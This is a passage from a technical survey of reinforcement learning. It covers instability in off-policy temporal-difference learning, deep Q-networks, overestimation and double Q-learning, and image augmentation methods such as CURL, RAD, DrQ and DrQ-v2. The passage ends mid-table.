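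The stability proof covers only the average update. Huizhen Yu later proved that the random algorithm converges with probability one if the step size shrinks suitably. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Mahmood, Yu and colleagues, 2015) summarises both results. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2017) compared the method with one-step TD on Mountain Car, a standard problem where an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Emphatic TD reached a lower final error, both on-policy and off-policy. Off-policy, it was significantly slower, and ordinary TD briefly reached a still lower error before rising to its final level.

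### Why deep learning largely passed these methods by

Patterson and colleagues write that practitioners complain about the complexity and poor performance of these algorithms and prefer off-policy TD with heuristics that reduce variance. All of these algorithms use importance sampling, which is noisy. Gradient-TD methods also add a second step size, which Sutton and colleagues say users must tune for each problem. The corrections can slow learning on problems where ordinary TD would not diverge.

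The projection in the projected Bellman error assumes that the available value functions form a flat surface. This is true of linear combinations of fixed features, but a neural network's value functions form a curved surface. In 2009, Maei and colleagues extended gradient-TD to smooth non-linear functions by treating the surface as flat near the current weights. Their update requires multiplying a vector by the network's second derivatives, and few people adopted it. Emphatic TD's stability theorem covers only value functions that are linear in their features.

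Patterson and colleagues removed the need for second derivatives with an identity that Bo Dai and others had applied to the Bellman error in 2017. For any number x, x² is the largest value that 2xh − h² can take, which it reaches at h = x. Applied to every state, this gives:

PBE(w) = maximum over h of Σ d(s) ( 2E[δ | s]h(s) − h(s)² )

The expected TD error is no longer squared, so one sample is enough. The function h can be a second neural network or a second output of the first one. The choice of h determines the objective, which is the full Bellman error if h can be any function and the original projected error if h is linear in the same features as v. On four small control tasks with neural networks, Patterson and colleagues found their algorithm more stable across runs and less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives.

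### Deep versions in 2025 and 2026

The new methods mostly build on TDRC, a variant of TDC with a penalty that pulls z towards zero. TDRC can use one step size for both sets of weights, and it performed well with a penalty coefficient of 1 on several problems. The penalty also weakens the correction, and the method approaches ordinary TD as the coefficient grows. In the left-right example at w = 10, a coefficient of 1 lowers the settled value of z from 0.8 to 0.57. The correction is then −1.54, too small to offset the +2 from the TD term, so w diverges again whatever the two step sizes. A coefficient below 0.2 would keep this example stable.

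Elelimy and colleagues extended the generalised objective from one-step targets to λ-returns, the blend of n-step returns that TD(λ) uses. They first applied it to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic algorithm, by replacing the critic's semi-gradient update. They tested the resulting Gradient PPO on four simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, with 30 runs each. It clearly beat PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, performed about the same on Walker and Hopper, and ran at the same speed. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they tuned Gradient PPO but left PPO at its usual defaults. It is also weak evidence about off-policy learning, since PPO trains on recent data from its own policy.

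Their second algorithm, QRC(λ), is a form of Q-learning that updates on each step as it arrives and stores no experience. It outperformed StreamQ, a recent method for the same setting, on all five of MinAtar's simplified Atari-like games, again over 30 runs. In both sets of experiments, TDRC's penalty improved on plain TDC and GTD2, though the gain was smaller in MinAtar.

Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, reported the first gradient-TD method to compete with semi-gradient methods on the full Atari games. Their algorithm trains a chain of Q-functions, usually five, each learning from targets computed by the one before it. An earlier semi-gradient version, iterated TD, treated these targets as constants. The new algorithm also adjusts each function so that the next one can match its targets more easily. The first function in the chain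 stays frozen between periodic updates.

They first checked the method on the counterexamples of the 1990s. On Baird's star problem with γ = 0.99, ordinary TD and iterated TD diverged, while the gradient version converged. It also converged on Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's on-policy ring. The semi-gradient methods learned faster when the direction of the spiral was reversed, and also on the hall problem, which Baird designed to show the weakness of the residual gradient. These tests used exact expected updates and no second network, so they check the objective but not the sampled algorithm.

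In the larger experiments, they combined the method with three existing agents: DQN; soft actor-critic (SAC), which handles continuous actions; and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from a fixed dataset. They measured the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score.

| Test | Baseline | Area under the curve, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Atari games, 100 million frames | DQN | 20% higher |
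| 6 MuJoCo tasks, 1 million steps | SAC | 7% higher |
| 10 Atari games, fixed dataset | CQL | about double |
| 10 Atari games, larger network, prioritised replay and 3-step returns | improved DQN | 5% higher |
| The same, with 16 times as many updates per step | improved DQN | about 30% higher |

On the first test, QRC, which applies TDRC to a single Q-function, reached about 70% of DQN's area. Adding the correction to DQN therefore slowed learning, and the gain came from combining it with the chain. The last figure in the table comes from the plot, which shows each method as a percentage of the baseline, whereas the text accompanying the plot has "130% higher".

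The advantage was largest when the agent learned from a fixed dataset or reused its experience heavily, and QRC also overtook the semi-gradient methods in both settings. When the agent made only one update every 32 steps, all the methods performed about equally. This pattern would be expected if the missing gradient term matters most when an agent trains heavily on old data. However, higher scores do not establish that the baselines' value estimates were diverging.

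The method needs more arithmetic per update, but total training time rose by only a few minutes. Vincent and colleagues do not prove that it converges. Theory for the underlying updates with neural networks is recent. In 2025, Elelimy and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for TDC with non-linear functions. In 2026, *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* derived exact gradients for TDC with a neural network whose weights stay within fixed bounds, and used them to analyse training with a higher learning rate for the final layer than for the rest.

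## 2013 to 2018: deep Q-networks and the first large test of the triad

After the counterexamples of the 1990s, most researchers stayed with linear approximators, for which they could prove convergence. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) instead trained a convolutional network with Q-learning on seven Atari games, using only the screen image and the score. This first deep Q-network (DQN) had all three ingredients of the triad and no guarantee of convergence, yet they reported no divergence in any experiment. The network beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

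The better-known version of DQN appeared in *Nature* in 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. They trained a separate network on each of 49 games, with the same settings for all of them and about 38 days of play per game. DQN outscored the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29.

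### What replay and the target network do

Consecutive frames of a game look almost the same, so an agent that trains on them in order makes many similar updates in a row. DQN instead stores its last million steps and, after every four new steps, trains on 32 random ones, so it uses each step about eight times on average. This method, called experience replay, also weakens a feedback loop between the policy and the data. If the agent's value estimates favour moving left, most new data come from the left of the screen, and if the estimates then favour moving right, the data shift too. Because the stored steps come from many past policies, the training data change more slowly.

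Replay requires off-policy learning, one element of the triad, because the stored steps come from older policies. Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning for that reason. If a single fixed policy filled the buffer, uniform sampling would preserve how often that policy visits each state. As the policy changes, the state frequencies in the buffer move further from those of the current policy.

The target network addresses a different problem. Successive screens look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for one state usually also raises the estimate for the next state, and therefore the target. The 2013 algorithm computes its targets from the network it is training, while the 2015 version uses a frozen copy that it replaces every 10,000 steps. Between replacements, the network fits fixed targets, as in supervised learning. Mnih and colleagues also limited the error in each update to between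 −1 and 1. When they disabled replay or the target network, scores fell.

The two-state example shows why freezing the target is not a cure. Its estimates are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, and every reward is zero. Suppose the agent updates only state 1 and the frozen copy holds the weight w⁻. The target is then 2γw⁻, and training moves w towards that value and no further. The next copy sets w⁻ to 2γw⁻, so the following target is 2γ times larger again. After k copies:

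w = (2γ)ᵏ × (starting value of w)

With γ = 0.99, each copy multiplies w by 1.98. The weight still diverges for any γ above ½, as it does without a target network, but more slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and a copy every 100 updates, w needs about 1,400 updates to grow as much as it would in 100 without one.

Many later agents, including soft actor-critic (SAC), move the copy a small fraction of the way towards the trained network after every update. In this example, that version diverges for the same discount factors. Researchers have since proved that target networks can guarantee convergence under additional conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DQN more modestly, saying that replay and target networks made learning stable enough in practice but did not eliminate the instability.

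Freezing the targets also makes them out of date. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) tracked DQN between updates of the frozen target network on four simplified Atari-like games. In 97.8% of their snapshots, the network being trained was already closer to the next frozen copy than the current copy was. They still describe target networks as the standard in value-based agents, despite several proposals to remove them.

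### Overestimation and double Q-learning

Q-learning has another source of error, which occurs even with a lookup table. Its target uses the highest of several estimates, which is likely to be too high. Suppose that all m actions in a state are worth 0 and that each estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The highest estimate is below x only if all m are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)ᵐ, so its average is (m − 1)/(m + 1). This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of an Atari joystick.

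Thrun and Schwartz described this overestimation bias in 1993. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed that it can arise whatever the source of the estimation errors, and whether or not the errors are independent. If all m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

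Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. Suppose taking the maximum adds a bias of c in every state and the errors never average out. The total excess B satisfies B = γ(B + c), so B = γc/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 99c, so a bias of 0.1 per state becomes an excess of 9.9. This error is large but finite, whereas the error in the two-state example grows without bound. An excess that was the same for every action would not harm the policy, because the ranking of actions would not change, but in practice the excess varies between states and actions.

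Hado van Hasselt had proposed a remedy, double Q-learning, in 2010. The agent learns two value functions from different data, and uses one to choose the best next action and the other to value it:

target = r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

If Q₁ overrates an action by chance, Q₂ is not especially likely to overrate the same one. But using Q₂ to value the action Q₁ picks biases the estimate downward when the actions differ in value, as *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) explains. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and Q₁ picks the worse one a fifth of the time. If Q₂ is right on average, the estimate averages 0.8 instead of 1.

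Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver modified DQN so that the network being trained chose the action and the existing target network estimated its value. This was the only change in their version, Double DQN. Ordinary DQN had overestimated values in all 49 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. The score on Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

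In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's value estimates climbed so high that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN was much more stable on both games. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver concluded that overestimation, rather than the combination of off-policy learning and function approximation, had caused the instability. Their experiment cannot fully support that conclusion, because overestimation may have introduced an initial error that the triad's feedback then amplified. In that case, removing the initial error would also have restored stability.

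### Longer returns

An n-step return relies less on the value estimate as n grows, because it multiplies that estimate by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.99 for one step and 0.90 for ten. Ten steps are too few to stabilize the two-state example. If state 2 leads to itself forever and the agent updates only state 1, the target is 2γⁿw, and w keeps growing unless n is at least 69. If the agent updates both states equally often, n must be at least 19.

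Longer returns reduce overestimation much more, because the agent takes a maximum only once every n steps. By the same reasoning, the total excess is γⁿc/(1 − γⁿ). At n = 10 this is about 9.5c, a tenth of the one-step figure.

The drawbacks of n-step returns are noisier targets and older data. After the first reward, the rewards in a stored n-step return depend on actions that an earlier policy chose, and the simple formula does not correct for this. Researchers still found n-step returns useful in several DQN variants, and in 2022 proposed them as a remedy for instability when learning from pixels.

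### The 2018 study

DQN failed less often than the idea of a deadly triad would suggest. Van Hasselt and colleagues investigated this in 2018 by varying the degree of each ingredient. They adjusted bootstrapping with returns of 1, 3 or 10 steps, since longer returns bootstrap less, and function approximation with four network sizes. To make the data more off-policy, they used prioritised replay, which samples a stored step with probability proportional to the size of its last TD error raised to a power. They tried powers of 0 (uniform sampling), ½, 1 and 2, and ran the last three with and without a correction that gives over-sampled steps smaller updates.

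They also compared four ways to compute the target:

| Method | Network that chooses the next action | Network that values it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Trained | Trained | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Frozen copy | Trained | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | Frozen copy | Frozen copy | Low, close to double Q-learning |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | Trained | Frozen copy | About 10% |

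The researchers tested all 336 combinations of four targets, three return lengths, seven replay schemes and four network sizes. They ran each combination three times on each of 57 games, for 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each. They recorded the largest absolute Q-value during each run and counted the run as showing soft divergence if that value exceeded 100, the largest absolute value a true Q-value could have.

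No run diverged to values too large for the computer to represent, but soft divergence was common. Estimates often rose above a million early in training and then fell back below 100, much as they did in the two-state example with an extra parameter. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports that SAC agents that make many updates per step do not recover in this way.

Comparing the four targets helps to separate overestimation from the feedback that target networks interrupt. Inverse double Q-learning reduces overestimation but still takes its values from the network in training, and it roughly halved the rate of soft divergence. Double Q-learning also reduces overestimation but takes its values from the frozen copy, and its rate was about a third of the inverse version's. If overestimation were the only cause, the two methods should have been about equally stable.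 The 2015 explanation was therefore right that overestimation contributes to instability, but it missed the role of the feedback.

The other three comparisons pool the results over all the remaining settings:

| Change | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Return length, from 1 to 10 steps | 94% to 21% | Also fell |
| Network size, from smallest to largest | 53% to 67% | About 10% throughout |
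| Replay, from uniform to strongly prioritised | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues stated six hypotheses in advance, and the results supported five. They expected unbounded divergence to be rare, and soft divergence to be less common with target networks, less overestimation and longer returns, and more common with stronger prioritisation. They also expected larger networks to diverge less, reasoning that a network with enough capacity can store each value almost separately, like a table, but for Q-learning, larger networks diverged more.

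The support for the prioritisation hypothesis is less direct than it looks. Prioritised replay changes the mix of states, as in the counterexamples, but it also selects the steps with the largest errors, and those errors may cause some of the extra divergence. Leaving out the correction for over-sampling raised the divergence rate by up to 10 percentage points.

The drop from 94% to 21% with longer returns is also hard to attribute to a single mechanism. Ten-step returns would not stabilise the two-state example at γ = 0.99, but they greatly reduce how much overestimates accumulate, and Q-learning overestimates the most.

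These rates seem to conflict with the 2013 result. The original DQN used one-step Q-learning without a frozen copy, and its layers were the same size as those of the second-largest network in the 2018 study. The results may differ because the studies measured value estimates differently. Mnih and colleagues tracked the average estimate over a fixed set of states that a random policy had visited. The 2018 study recorded the largest estimate anywhere, so it could detect a spike in a few states that an average would hide.

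### Divergence and scores

Across the 57 games, settings with soft divergence tended to have lower median scores. Agents using one-step returns had many impossible value estimates and played poorly, and heavy prioritisation was associated with high estimates and low scores.

Some Q-learning settings were exceptions to this relationship. Their estimates were around 1,000, yet they still played fairly well, presumably because the errors left the ranking of the actions roughly intact. The larger networks produced the best scores, even though they diverged most often with Q-learning. The best setting used plain Q-learning, the least stable of the four targets, with 10-step returns, the second-largest network and uniform replay. Its median score over the 57 games was about 75% of the human level. Long returns seem to have provided much of the stability that a target network provides in DQN.

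The evidence is a correlation across settings, and each setting affects more than stability. A longer return, for example, also passes reward information back to earlier states faster, which could raise scores by itself.

The experiment's small scale also limits its findings. Each run lasted 20 million frames, compared with the 200 million that DQN's developers used, so the study could miss estimates that go wrong later in training. The networks were small too, with two convolutional layers to DQN's three. The smallest had 4 and 8 filters in those layers and the largest had 32 and 64, so the trend with size covers a narrow range. The researchers also enlarged the convolutional and fully connected layers together, so they could not tell which made learning less stable.

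The threshold of 100 is loose, because a player would need a reward of 1 on every step, forever, to reach it. In the 2015 experiments, DQN's average estimates for Space Invaders and Seaquest stayed below 11. An estimate of 60 could therefore be badly wrong without counting as soft divergence. The percentages probably understate how often the values were inaccurate.

### How one update changes every value

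The 2018 study measured how often estimates diverged but did not derive when they should. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, calculated how a single update changes the Q-values of all states and actions at once. For a small step size α, the result is approximately:

Q_new = Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

Here Q is the vector of all current estimates and TQ is the vector of their expected targets. D is a diagonal matrix of each state–action pair's share of the replay data. Each entry of K is the dot product of the gradients of two pairs' estimates, which measures how much updating one estimate changes the other.

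In this formula, K comes from function approximation, D from off-policy data and TQ from bootstrapping, and the effects of these three parts of the triad multiply. With a lookup table, K is the identity matrix, so updating one estimate does not change the others. In the two-state example, K has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so an update to state 1 moves state 2's estimate twice as far as state 1's.

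For linear approximators, Achiam and colleagues proved that learning is stable if the step size is small enough and every pair i satisfies:

(1 + γ) × Σ |K_ij| d_j ≤ (1 − γ) × K_ii d_i

The sum runs over all other pairs j, and d is a pair's share of the data. Under this condition, every update shrinks the largest error. At γ = 0.99, the combined spillover from all other pairs can be at most 1/199 of a pair's own effect. The paper calls the condition extremely restrictive and accepts that it may not explain why linear TD learning usually works. The condition guarantees stability, but an agent that violates it need not diverge. Neural networks add a further difficulty because K changes during training.

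The analysis suggests that learning can fail in several ways. The step size may be so large that the approximation no longer holds, or that updates overshoot their targets. The network may generalise too broadly. The buffer may contain too little data about some actions, so that their estimates change only through updates to other actions and are never corrected. Broad generalisation and missing data reinforce each other. If updates to common actions raise the estimates of missing ones, bootstrapping then raises the targets for the common actions, and their next updates raise the missing ones again. Data are scarcest at the start of training, which is consistent with the early spikes in the Atari study.

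Achiam and colleagues also measured K in untrained, fully connected networks on data from three simulated robots. Wider networks tended to have larger diagonal entries, so each update moved its own estimate further. An update's effect on other pairs, relative to its effect on its own pair, showed no clear link with width but rose with depth. This may explain why the network-size hypothesis failed, since widening a network made its updates larger without making it more like a table. The comparison is loose because the Atari networks were convolutional and their optimiser, Adam, rescales each step.

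If spillover causes divergence, cancelling it should remove the need for a target network. Achiam and colleagues tested this with the PreQN algorithm. For each batch, PreQN computes K and solves KZ = δ for Z, where δ is the vector of TD errors. It then uses Z in place of δ in the update, so each estimate in the batch moves in proportion to its own TD error. The algorithm shrinks the step whenever the actual changes are not aligned with those errors.

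PreQN, which had no target network and only one Q-function, was tested against SAC and TD3, two standard actor-critic agents, on five MuJoCo tasks with seven runs each. It did better than both on some tasks, including Swimmer and Ant, and worse on others, including Hopper. It also ran more than 50% slower than the version of SAC used in the tests.

These results came from networks with sine activations, which have less spillover. With the more common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero), PreQN sometimes diverged, and lowering the learning rate fixed this but noticeably reduced scores. Cancelling spillover within a batch does not prevent spillover to pairs outside it. Less spillover also did not guarantee higher scores. TD3's updates matched their targets more closely with sine activations than with ReLU, but its scores were generally lower, although the researchers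 had not retuned its settings.

### A later test of overestimation

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, ran Double DQN on all 57 Atari games, five times each, and found that it still overestimated action values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. They attribute this to the target network, which is a delayed copy of the trained network and so shares many of its errors.

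Their alternative follows the 2010 method more closely. It trains two Q-functions on different batches, and each one estimates the action values used in the other's targets. They share all layers except the last. Overestimation fell in 42 games, and scores improved in 47. The average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

Separating the two Q-functions more fully reduced overestimation again but did not raise scores. With two fully separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the improvement over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each of those networks its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and substantially lowered the scores on a subset of 11 games. The agents with shared layers played better despite their less accurate values, perhaps because both Q-functions helped to train the same features.

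## 2019 to 2021: learning control from pixels instead of low-dimensional state

The Atari agents always learned from the screen, so their results do not separate the difficulty of estimating values from the difficulty of learning to interpret images. The DeepMind Control Suite allows this separation because a task has the same physics and rewards whether the agent receives images or a low-dimensional state. For the two-legged walker, the state is 18 numbers. The usual image input is three consecutive 84-by-84-pixel colour frames, or 63,504 numbers.

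### One algorithm, two kinds of input

In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2021, first released in 2019), Yarats, Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on six tasks, both from pixels and from low-dimensional state. The scores below are averages over ten runs. The highest possible score is 1,000, since an episode has 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 each.

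| Task | Training episodes | SAC from pixels | SAC from state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 1,000 | 645 | 945 |
| Walker, walk | 1,000 | 33 | 974 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 2,000 | 593 | 981 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 2,000 | 758 | 860 |
| Reacher, easy | 2,500 | 121 | 953 |
| Cheetah, run | 3,000 | 366 | 836 |

A walker trained on images barely moved, while one trained on state came close to a perfect score. This was puzzling because the stacked images contain most of the same information. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) reasoned that an agent with the right representation should learn from pixels about as fast as from state. The usual explanation for the gap was that rewards provide too little signal to train a large encoder.

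### Reconstruction, and the losses that may change the encoder

If rewards provide too little signal to train the encoder, one remedy is to give it a second task. An autoencoder pairs the encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector, with a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector. The reconstruction error trains both networks, so the encoder learns from every image, even when the reward is zero.

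Yarats and colleagues started with a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution and draws the vector from it at random. The coefficient β weights a penalty that keeps this distribution close to a standard one. They pretrained the β-VAE on images from a random policy, then alternated between training SAC on its vectors for a number of steps with the encoder frozen and updating the β-VAE. Scores rose as the encoder updates became more frequent, but even with an update after every step, the agent scored lower than SAC trained on state. The encoder learned only from the reconstruction error, so nothing adapted it to the task.

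They then let the actor, critic and β-VAE losses all change the encoder. Training became unstable, and the scores fell below those of the alternating version. They traced the instability to two causes:

- **The random draw.** Smaller values of β, which make the vector less random, improved both stability and scores. Yarats and colleagues therefore switched to a deterministic autoencoder.
- **The actor's gradients.** When the actor and critic share an encoder, each actor update to the encoder also changes the critic's ratings, so the actor's objective moves while the actor is optimising it. Blocking these gradients improved the results considerably.

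Blocking the actor's gradients from the encoder loses little information about the task, because SAC trains its policy to match a distribution computed from the Q-values. The critic's TD loss can therefore train the encoder to extract the features the actor needs. Blocking the gradients does slow the flow of information to the encoder, so Yarats and colleagues updated the target copy of the encoder faster than the target copy of the critic head.

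The resulting agent, SAC-AE, trains its encoder with only the reconstruction and critic losses. It roughly matched PlaNet and SLAC, two agents that learn to predict how the environment changes, and performed much better than they did when coloured balls bounced around in the background. Yarats and colleagues suggested that the β-VAE did worse because its randomness added to the instability from bootstrapping, off-policy data and joint training.

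### Contrastive learning

CURL replaced reconstruction with a matching task. For each stack of frames in a batch, the agent cuts two random 84-by-84 crops from images of 100 by 100 pixels. The encoder turns one crop into a vector q, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other into a vector k₊. The loss is:

−log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ exp(qᵀWk) ]

Here W is a learned matrix, and the sum runs over the vectors k from all 512 stacks in the batch. The loss is small when q matches the other crop of its own stack better than it matches crops of the other stacks. The gradients of this loss and the critic's TD loss both train the encoder, with equal weight.

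Srinivas and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. When they stopped the critic's gradients before the convolutional layers, the agent still learned near-optimal behaviour on many tasks but did much worse on the cheetah. When they kept the contrastive loss but trained SAC on uncropped images, it scored on average twice as high as plain SAC from pixels. Training SAC on cropped images as well improved most tasks further, so cropping helped independently of the contrastive loss.

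"CURL: Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning" describes training a network to predict the low-dimensional state from the images. The prediction error was low on the tasks where CURL learned as efficiently as SAC from state, higher on the cheetah and walker, and highest on the humanoid and swimmer, where no pixel-based method known at the time had made progress. The paper suggested that the images might lack information those tasks require.

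### Random shifts, step by step

In April 2020, two groups independently dropped the extra loss and kept the altered images. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, called their method RAD. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, called theirs DrQ, for data-regularised Q. DrQ uses random-shift augmentation, which works as follows:

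1. The agent draws a batch of steps from the replay buffer. Each step includes a stack of frames for the current state and another for the next state.
2. It pads each 84-by-84 frame with 4 pixels on every side by repeating the border pixels. The frame is now 92 by 92.
3. It cuts an 84-by-84 window from the padded frame at a random position. With 9 horizontal and 9 vertical positions, there are 81 possible results, and the picture moves by at most 4 pixels in each direction.
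4. It moves all frames in a stack by the same amount, so the apparent motion between them stays intact. The current and next states receive separate random shifts.
5. The actor and critic train on the shifted images. The agent picks new shifts whenever it draws the same step again, and it uses the original images when it acts.

RAD's versions differ slightly. They either crop a larger image or place the whole image at a random position in a larger blank frame.

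Kostrikov and colleagues justify the procedure with a simple assumption: moving the picture by a few pixels does not change the value of any action. All shifted copies of a state should therefore have the same Q-value, and the agent can average over them. DrQ averages the target over K shifts of the next state:

target = r + γ × (1/K) Σ Q(shifted s′, a′)

DrQ averages the target over K random shifts of the next state and the squared error over M shifts of the current state. The main experiments with SAC used K = M = 2. With K = M = 1, DrQ is almost the same as RAD. Both averages improved scores on the test tasks, but shifts alone produced a large gain over plain SAC.

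DrQ's encoder has four convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer that reduces their 39,200 outputs to 50 numbers. The actor and critic share the convolutional layers, but only the critic's TD loss trains them, with no auxiliary loss.

### How far the gap closed

Laskin and colleagues compared these methods after 500,000 simulator steps, which is 500 episodes:

| Task | SAC from pixels | SAC-AE | CURL | RAD | SAC from state |
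|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 192 | 884 | 926 | 947 | 923 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 419 | 735 | 845 | 863 | 848 |
| Reacher, easy | 145 | 627 | 929 | 955 | 923 |
| Cheetah, run | 197 | 550 | 518 | 728 | 795 |
| Walker, walk | 42 | 847 | 902 | 918 | 948 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 312 | 794 | 959 | 974 | 974 |
| Average | 218 | 740 | 847 | 898 | 902 |

RAD almost eliminated the average gap between learning from pixels and learning from state by changing only the training images. After 100,000 steps, RAD averaged 717 and SAC trained from state averaged 774. But on the walker task, RAD scored 504 and SAC from state scored 891.

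Comparisons this early in training depend heavily on the baseline. On the walker at 100,000 steps, SAC from state scored 891 in RAD's table but 604 in DrQ's. On the cheetah, it scored 616 in RAD's table and 228 in DrQ's. DrQ itself scored 344 on the cheetah, well above the 228 baseline but well below the 616 one.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested random shifts on Atari 100k, adding them and small random changes in brightness to a DQN variant with 10-step returns. The median score over 26 games rose from 5.8% to 26.8% of the human level.

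### DrQ-v2 and 3-step returns

DrQ still failed on the hardest bodies in the suite. Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) improved it with several changes in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*. The new version, DrQ-v2, replaces SAC with DDPG, an older actor-critic method whose actor outputs one action, with random noise added for exploration. SAC rewards the policy for being random, and its automatic tuning of this bonus sometimes reduced exploration too early. The bonus also makes n-step returns awkward, because the agent has to estimate it for every step in the return.

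With DDPG, the target is a plain 3-step return:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ × (the lower of two target critics' estimates)

DrQ-v2 uses the lower of its two critics' estimates to counteract overestimation. The critics share an encoder, and unlike DrQ, DrQ-v2 keeps no target copy of it, so the latest encoder processes both current and later images. Only the critic heads have slowly updated copies. As in DrQ, only the critic's loss trains the encoder. DrQ-v2 also smooths the randomly shifted images with bilinear interpolation, replacing each pixel with the average of the four nearest pixel values.

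Yarats and colleagues chose longer returns because these spread reward information faster, and found that 3 and 5 steps both beat a single step. At γ = 0.99, 3-step returns also cut the build-up of overestimates to about a third of the one-step level, but they are far too short to stabilise the two-state example.

The other changes were a replay buffer ten times larger, a learning rate ten times lower, and exploration noise that shrinks during training. Yarats and colleagues added the main changes one after another on three tasks, so the measured gain from each may depend on the order.

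DrQ-v2 was the first model-free agent to solve humanoid locomotion tasks from images. Model-free agents do not learn to predict their environment. The humanoid has 21 controllable joints, and learning took about 30 million steps, or 86 hours on one graphics processor. DreamerV2, which learns a predictive model, needed a similar number of steps but took about 340 hours. It still did better than DrQ-v2 on several tasks, including swinging a two-link pendulum upright. The humanoid result also weakens the suggestion that images lack the necessary information, since DrQ-v2 needed only three stacked frames.

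### Better representations or learned invariance

The SAC-AE and CURL papers attributed their gains to better representations, arguing that an auxiliary loss helps the encoder extract the relevant features, which makes control easy. The RAD (Laskin et al.) and DrQ (Kostrikov et al.) papers emphasised invariance, arguing that the agent learns to ignore the position of the picture within the frame and so cannot overfit to exact pixel locations.

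Kostrikov and colleagues' main evidence for overfitting came from training SAC with five encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Scores fell as the encoders grew, and random image shifts removed most of the difference. More updates per step hurt some tasks without shifts but improved learning with them. This evidence is indirect because the five encoders came from different published agents, so they differed in design as well as size, and because the experiment compared scores instead of prediction errors on unseen images.

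Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects of cropping separately, hiding the edges of the image and moving the rest. Moving the image produced most of the gain, and hiding the edges made little difference. On some tasks, a frame only 2 pixels wider and taller than the image was enough for the full benefit. They also found that the encoder's activity was strongest at the walker's forward knee without augmentation, but covered the edges of the whole body with random crops.

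Random shifts let the TD loss train an encoder that had previously failed, without adding rewards or an auxiliary loss. This undermines the idea that rewards are too scarce to train an encoder. The signal was sufficient, but something in the training process had prevented the agent from using it. Shifts may have helped by teaching the encoder invariance, but later researchers proposed other explanations, including that shifts smooth the gradients reaching the encoder and that they preserve the network's ability to keep learning.

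### When augmentation destabilises training

Both 2020 studies found that small shifts or crops of the images helped most on the control tasks. This suggests that invariance is not the whole explanation, since stronger changes might then be expected to help more. Stronger augmentation sometimes made training diverge, and Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) identified two reasons in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*.

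RAD and DrQ alter the next state's image as well as the current one, so each random alteration changes the target for the same stored step. If distorting the colours moves the next state's estimate between 8 and 12, the target varies by almost 4 while the reward stays the same. Hansen and colleagues argue that such noisy targets can cause divergence through the deadly triad. They also point to over-regularisation. If the network cannot fit the altered images well, the errors on those images dominate the gradient and distort the estimates for ordinary images too. Even after training with small shifts, DrQ's critic gave slightly different values to shifted and unshifted images.

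SVEA computes targets from unaltered next states and trains the critic on both altered and unaltered current states. The actor trains only on unaltered images and is meant to benefit from the encoder it shares with the critic.

In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) found that this works for changes of colour or background but largely fails for rotations and large shifts. A convolutional encoder can learn to ignore colour, but its output still changes when the image is shifted or rotated. The critic head can learn to compensate, but the actor is never trained on such images. Their method, SADA, therefore trains the actor on altered images too, while the critic evaluates the actor's actions from unaltered ones.

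They trained agents on six tasks with strong alterations, including rotations of up to 180 degrees, and tested them on images altered in similar ways. SADA learned about as fast as DrQ did without strong augmentation. The scores below are averages on the altered test images:

| Use of strong augmentation in training | Rotated or shifted images | Changed colours or backgrounds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
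| SADA | 690 | 658 | 674 |
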